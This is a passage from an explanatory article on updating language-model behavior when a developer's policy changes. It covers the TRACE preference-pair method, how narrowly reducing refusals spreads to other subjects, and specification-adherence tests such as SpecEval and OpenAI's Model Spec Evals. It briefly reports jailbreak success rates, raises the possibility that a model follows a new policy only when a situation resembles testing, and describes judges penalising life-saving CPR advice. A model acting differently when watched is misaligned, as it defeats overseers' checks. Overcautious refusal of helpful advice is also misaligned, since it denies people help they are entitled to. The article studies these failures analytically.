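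A stronger model first reads both answers in each old pair and decides whether each complies with the new policy. Software then sorts the pairs:

| Old preferred answer | Old rejected answer | What TRACE does |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks the new policy | Complies | Inverts the pair |
| Breaks the new policy | Breaks the new policy | Punishes both answers, or trains on a correction |
| Complies | Either | Retains the old behavior |

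The middle row is needed because when the previously preferred response breaks the new rules, the previously rejected one may break them too.

Suppose the developer in the Lindgren example has an old pair for the question "Where does Marta Lindgren live?" The preferred answer gave her street and house number, and the rejected one politely declined. The new policy forbids giving out the home addresses of private people, so TRACE inverts the pair and minimizes

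−log σ(β · Δ(old rejected, old preferred))

At the start, neither probability has changed, so Δ is 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If, after some training, the polite refusal is four times as likely as before and the address is a quarter as likely, then Δ = log 4 − log ¼ = 2.77. With β = 0.5, σ(βΔ) = 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22.

If the rejected answer had also given her address, but with the wrong house number, inverting the pair would train the model to give out that wrong address, which could lead people to a neighbor's home. TRACE instead makes both answers less likely with negative preference optimization, one of the methods that researchers tested on the two hundred invented authors.

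Making two bad answers less likely does not teach the model a good one. The developer can therefore have a person or another model write a compliant answer, such as an offer to explain how to contact the club, and train the model to prefer it to the answer favored under the old policy. In their evaluation, Sen Sharma and colleagues had a language model write these answers, and no human checked them.

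A pair about the town hall's address would go into the retained group. For pairs in this group, TRACE minimizes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions have moved from those it made before the update and is zero when they haven't changed.

The combined objective is

total = Σ wᵢ · Lᵢ + α · Σ KLⱼ

The first sum runs over the inverted and punished pairs, where Lᵢ is the loss for pair i and wᵢ is its weight. The second runs over the retained pairs, and α sets how strongly they limit changes to the model.

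TRACE weights each pair by comparing the change it would make to the model with the change a small reference batch would make. Suppose a model had only two parameters and the reference change was (2, −1). A pair with the change (1, −1) would score 2 × 1 + (−1) × (−1) = 3. A pair with the change (−1, 1) would score −3, and the revised method gives it no weight. The method then scales the remaining scores to add up to 1, so pairs that move the model toward the new policy get the most influence.

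Up to a third of the reference batch is retained pairs, and up to another third is inverted pairs. The software fills the rest by pairing a previously preferred answer from the punished group with a compliant answer chosen at random from the whole dataset. This part of the reference is crude because the two answers may address completely different questions.

### The policies TRACE had to change

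Sen Sharma and colleagues tested TRACE on three open models: Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. For a controlled test, they took 30,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public collection of safety ratings, and had GPT-4o write one answer that followed an old policy and one that broke it. They then changed the policy as follows:

| Subject | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Financial crime | Refuse to help | Unchanged |
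| Copyright and trademarks | Refuse to infringe | Unchanged |
| Personal attacks | Never insult or demean anyone | Give sharp, even confrontational criticism on request, without hate |
| Health | Give no specific medical advice | Also refuse to discuss alternative medicine |

This dataset is called SynthValueBench. A second test used the ratings in PKU-SafeRLHF itself, which cover 19 kinds of harm. The new policy ranked these harms by severity, allowed exceptions for purposes such as education or therapy, and required answers to acknowledge uncertainty. In one published example, a user with severe anxiety asks for help. The old model declines and recommends a professional, while the updated one suggests breathing exercises and a crisis line.

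In a less reassuring example, the updated model labels its paragraphs with the policy's internal codes, such as "R1" for the transparency requirement. It apparently learned some of the policy's wording along with the behavior, perhaps from the automatically written corrections.

### How TRACE compares with full retraining

The comparison model used ordinary DPO on a full set of preferences that matched the target policy. Sen Sharma and colleagues also tested U2A, an earlier method that selects bad answers to unlearn but does not teach better ones. All figures are averages over the three models, in percent:

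| | Full retraining | TRACE | U2A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the new policy, SynthValueBench | 100 | 70.2 | 54.7 |
| Attacks that succeeded by using a fictional scenario | 11.3 | 27.3 | 24.6 |
| Attacks that succeeded by telling the model not to refuse | 12.8 | 19.7 | 21.3 |
| General knowledge (MMLU), 70.6 before the update | 70.5 | 70.2 | 70.2 |
| Everyday reasoning (HellaSwag), 81.4 before the update | 81.3 | 78.2 | 80.8 |

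The score of 100 is the reference point for the agreement measure, so it does not mean the retrained model never broke a rule. The two ability scores come from the test on PKU-SafeRLHF.

Human annotators also compared the models' answers without knowing which model had written them. They preferred TRACE to U2A in 81.8 percent of comparisons on PKU-SafeRLHF and 85.3 percent on SynthValueBench. But they preferred full retraining to TRACE in 68.2 and 74.6 percent of comparisons, respectively. Sen Sharma and colleagues call TRACE's quality nearly equal to that of full retraining, which is hard to reconcile with this last result.

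On the agreement scores, TRACE closes about 34 percent of the gap between U2A and full retraining, or (70.2 − 54.7)/(100 − 54.7). The figure on the TRACE project page is 81.8 percent, but that is TRACE's win rate against U2A.

The 2025 paper is also inconsistent about the human comparison. It describes the comparison as converting models from the new policy back to the old one, but reports that the annotators chose the answer that best followed the new policy. For the "full" ratings, the team produced the changed PKU-SafeRLHF preferences with software rather than a new round of human work. How TRACE compares with careful human re-rating is still unknown.

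TRACE's design choices seem to matter. On Llama-3.1-8B with 20,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, 70.7 percent of TRACE's answers complied with the new policy, compared with 52.2 percent for a simpler use of DPO with the same judge. Without the sorting step, compliance fell to 58.1 percent. Without the term for retained pairs, it rose slightly to 71.5 percent, but the model's MMLU score dropped from 70.2 to 64.1. The same kind of policy check both sorted the pairs and judged compliance, so if it misapplied a rule, the model could be trained wrongly and still score well.

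Even if the results are taken at face value, about three in ten answers still broke the new policy. That failure rate might be tolerable for a change of tone but not for a ban on giving out home addresses. TRACE also requires the original preference data, which developers have but people who download a finished model usually do not. The old preference pairs can only teach a rule about situations they contain. For example, OpenAI's 2025 principles for agents, such as preferring actions that can be reversed, would need new examples if the old data consisted only of conversations.

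### When changing one rule changes others

A new policy may also relax a rule. For instance, a company that builds an assistant for security professionals may want fewer refusals on cybersecurity but no change elsewhere. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues tested whether training can make such a narrow change in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They used negative preference optimization to reduce refusals on one subject in Mistral and Qwen models of about 7 billion weights, then measured refusals on seven subjects.

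When they targeted cybersecurity, refusals on that subject fell from 67 to 6 percent in Mistral and from 93 to 10 percent in Qwen. Refusals of requests in a separate category, which they call safety, also fell, from 94 to 64 percent in Mistral and from 98 to 91 percent in Qwen. Targeting the safety category had much wider effects. The table shows refusal rates in percent before the change, after it, and after a version of the training that included retained data:

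| Subject | Mistral: before | After | With retained data | Qwen: before | After | With retained data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (target) | 94.0 | 36.6 | 40.9 | 98.0 | 18.3 | 16.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 67.0 | 10.0 | 69.5 | 93.0 | 13.0 | 55.0 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 39.5 | 56.5 | 100.0 | 62.0 | 70.0 |
| Toxicity | 100.0 | 96.5 | 94.0 | 100.0 | 71.0 | 83.0 |
| Medical and legal | 45.8 | 16.7 | 26.0 | 41.7 | 33.3 | 37.5 |

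The retained data consisted of refusals on the other subjects and ordinary harmless requests. It fully restored Mistral's refusals on cybersecurity but recovered less than a third of the loss on bias. In Qwen, it recovered about half the loss on cybersecurity.

A test of general knowledge would not have revealed the damage. Qwen's MMLU score fell only from 71.7 to 71.5, and Mistral's from 59.1 to 58.0. The scores held steady partly because the team stopped training before general knowledge dropped by more than 3 percent. But a developer that took the same precaution could easily conclude that its update had changed only one rule.

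Mushtaq and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' internal representations. In an early layer of Mistral, the representation of cybersecurity was most similar to that of safety, while safety overlapped with all the other subjects. This matches the pattern of side effects. If it holds more widely, developers could compare representations to choose retained data before training. The evidence so far covers two changed subjects, and a correlation cannot establish the cause.

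The results also leave open whether TRACE affects rules that did not change. Its retained pairs should limit such side effects, and SynthValueBench contains two unchanged rules, but Sen Sharma and colleagues report one overall agreement score. A gain on personal attacks could hide a loss on financial crime in that score. A developer that changes one rule should therefore test every rule separately, including those it meant to leave alone.

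### Keeping the policy outside the weights

A developer can avoid retraining a model for each policy revision if the model is given the policy each time it runs. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models from October 2025, works this way. A company supplies its own policy and a text, such as a user's message or a chatbot's draft answer, and the model checks whether the text complies. The company can change the rules by editing the policy.

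The new version takes effect at once and an auditor can read it, as with a system-prompt patch. Editing the policy does not change the weights, so it cannot damage them in the way Mushtaq and colleagues observed. The edit can still affect other decisions, because the model reads the whole policy each time.

The model has to process the policy again for each text, which takes time and computation. If it only classifies texts, it filters the chatbot's output without changing what the chatbot tends to write. A chatbot that still tends to give out addresses would need the classifier to catch each one, and the company would need something to show the user instead.

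The chatbot can also read the policy in its system prompt. But Varshney and colleagues' experiments with business rules showed that persistent users can often get a model to break rules that exist only in the prompt. Users may also be unable to see a policy placed there. In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI promises further transparency when it significantly adapts a model's behavior, for example through system messages.

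Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, describe a design between these two approaches. They add a small trainable layer to a model and keep the original layers frozen. When the model answers, it calculates word scores both with and without the new layer and combines them:

scores = λ · scores with the layer + (1 − λ) · scores without it

At λ = 0 the model behaves as before, at λ = 1 it shows the newly trained behavior, and the operator can choose any value in between or beyond. Adjusting λ would suit a revision about degree, such as how warm or brief an assistant should be, but it cannot add a rule that the layer was never trained on.

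The value of λ also needs testing. For a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, raising λ from 0.5 to 2 increased its win rate on one test of single answers from 14 to 31 percent, but lowered its score on second questions in a conversation from 7.5 to 5.6. Calculating both sets of scores requires more memory and makes the model slower.

### Testing a model against its own specification

A published specification makes it possible for outsiders to check a model's behavior against its developer's stated intentions. Ahmed and colleagues did this for 16 models from six companies. Their method, SpecEval, works as follows:

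1. Researchers divide a specification into separate statements, such as a rule about how to refuse.
2. A model invents situations that test each statement and writes prompts for them. Another step scores the prompts, and the researchers keep 20 per statement.
3. The models under test answer the prompts.
4. A judge model reads the statement, examples of good and bad answers, and the new answer, then decides whether the answer complies.

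They used 46 statements from OpenAI, 49 from Anthropic and 23 from Google's rules for Sparrow, an older chatbot, to produce 2,360 prompts. For their main measure, three-way consistency, a model from each company judged whether answers from that company's model followed the company's specification. Anthropic scored 81.6 percent, OpenAI 75.9 percent and Google 64 percent.

These percentages do not show how often the models break their rules in ordinary use. GPT-4.1 wrote the prompts, and the researchers selected them to produce a range of good and bad answers. Google's score is especially hard to interpret because, as Chan notes, it is unclear whether the Sparrow rules still apply to the company's models.

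Ahmed and colleagues consider three-way consistency a minimum standard, since a company's model should at least follow the company's rules as judged by the company's own judge model. But the same misunderstanding can affect both the answers and the verdicts. If a company's training taught its models that a street name without a house number is not an address, one model could reveal Lindgren's street and the judge model could approve the answer.

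Using judges from other companies helps only if they make different mistakes. When Ahmed and colleagues averaged the verdicts of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the scores changed little, so there was no strong sign that companies' models favored themselves. But the judges could still make the same mistake. One OpenAI statement asked the assistant to help prevent imminent harm while giving only generic advice and a disclaimer. The judges applied this wording literally and marked several models down for explaining how to perform CPR, even though CPR could save the person's life and so serve the statement's purpose. The researchers blame the statement as well as the judges. A developer that trained models on such verdicts would teach them the same mistake.

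An adherence score is meaningful only together with the version of the specification it was measured against. Under the old wording of OpenAI's refusal rule, GPT-4.1 did well because its refusals were short, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet did badly because its refusals were long and included commentary. OpenAI replaced that wording in September 2025, and some of Claude's longer answers might now pass unchanged. The Anthropic score likewise concerns the 2023 constitution, which the company has since replaced.

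### OpenAI's own test

OpenAI published a similar test in March 2026. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 prompts that cover 225 clauses of the Spec. GPT-5 Thinking judges the answers using the text of the Spec, the conversation and a short note on what compliance means in that case. It scores each answer five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and the answer passes if the median score is 6 or 7.

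| Model | Answers that complied |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

GPT-5 Thinking is both the judge and the highest scorer. This may be a coincidence, but if the model misread something the same way when answering and when judging, the error would go unnoticed. OpenAI reduced this risk by having people label sample answers and checking that the notes led to the same verdicts. The two-point lead over GPT-5.4 Thinking means little, since a score from 596 prompts has a margin of error of roughly 2.5 points.

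GPT-4o scored low partly because OpenAI trained it under earlier versions of the Spec. Guo and Wolfe acknowledge this but attribute much of the improvement to better models. To separate the two effects, OpenAI could score each model on both the version in force when it was trained and the latest one. The difference between the two scores would measure how much of the shortfall came from the rewritten policy.

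The prompts are mostly simple, everyday requests, with fewer than three per clause on average, so the test can miss failures that appear only in long or adversarial conversations. More prompts would help catch those failures, but a model may still follow the new policy only when a situation resembles training or a test, and follow the old one elsewhere. Even a perfect score on behavioral tests therefore cannot show that the old behavior is gone.

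Chan therefore recommends that developers publish evidence about their process as well as their models' behavior. They could explain how a specification influences the training data, who is responsible for adherence, how often they test for it, and what they found after release. An auditor could then ask whether the developer retrained a model after revising the specification, which may not be clear from the model's answers alone. Signatories of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already have to submit their specifications to the European Commission's AI Office, but they need to document adherence only for behavior linked to systemic risks.

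Such reports can also be wrong or misleading, and much of the detail about training data is commercially sensitive. Chan warns that if companies have to publish adherence scores, they may write vaguer rules that are easier to satisfy. For example, a company could replace a ban on giving out private people's home addresses, which is easy to test, with a promise to "respect privacy", which would probably score better but give Lindgren less protection.
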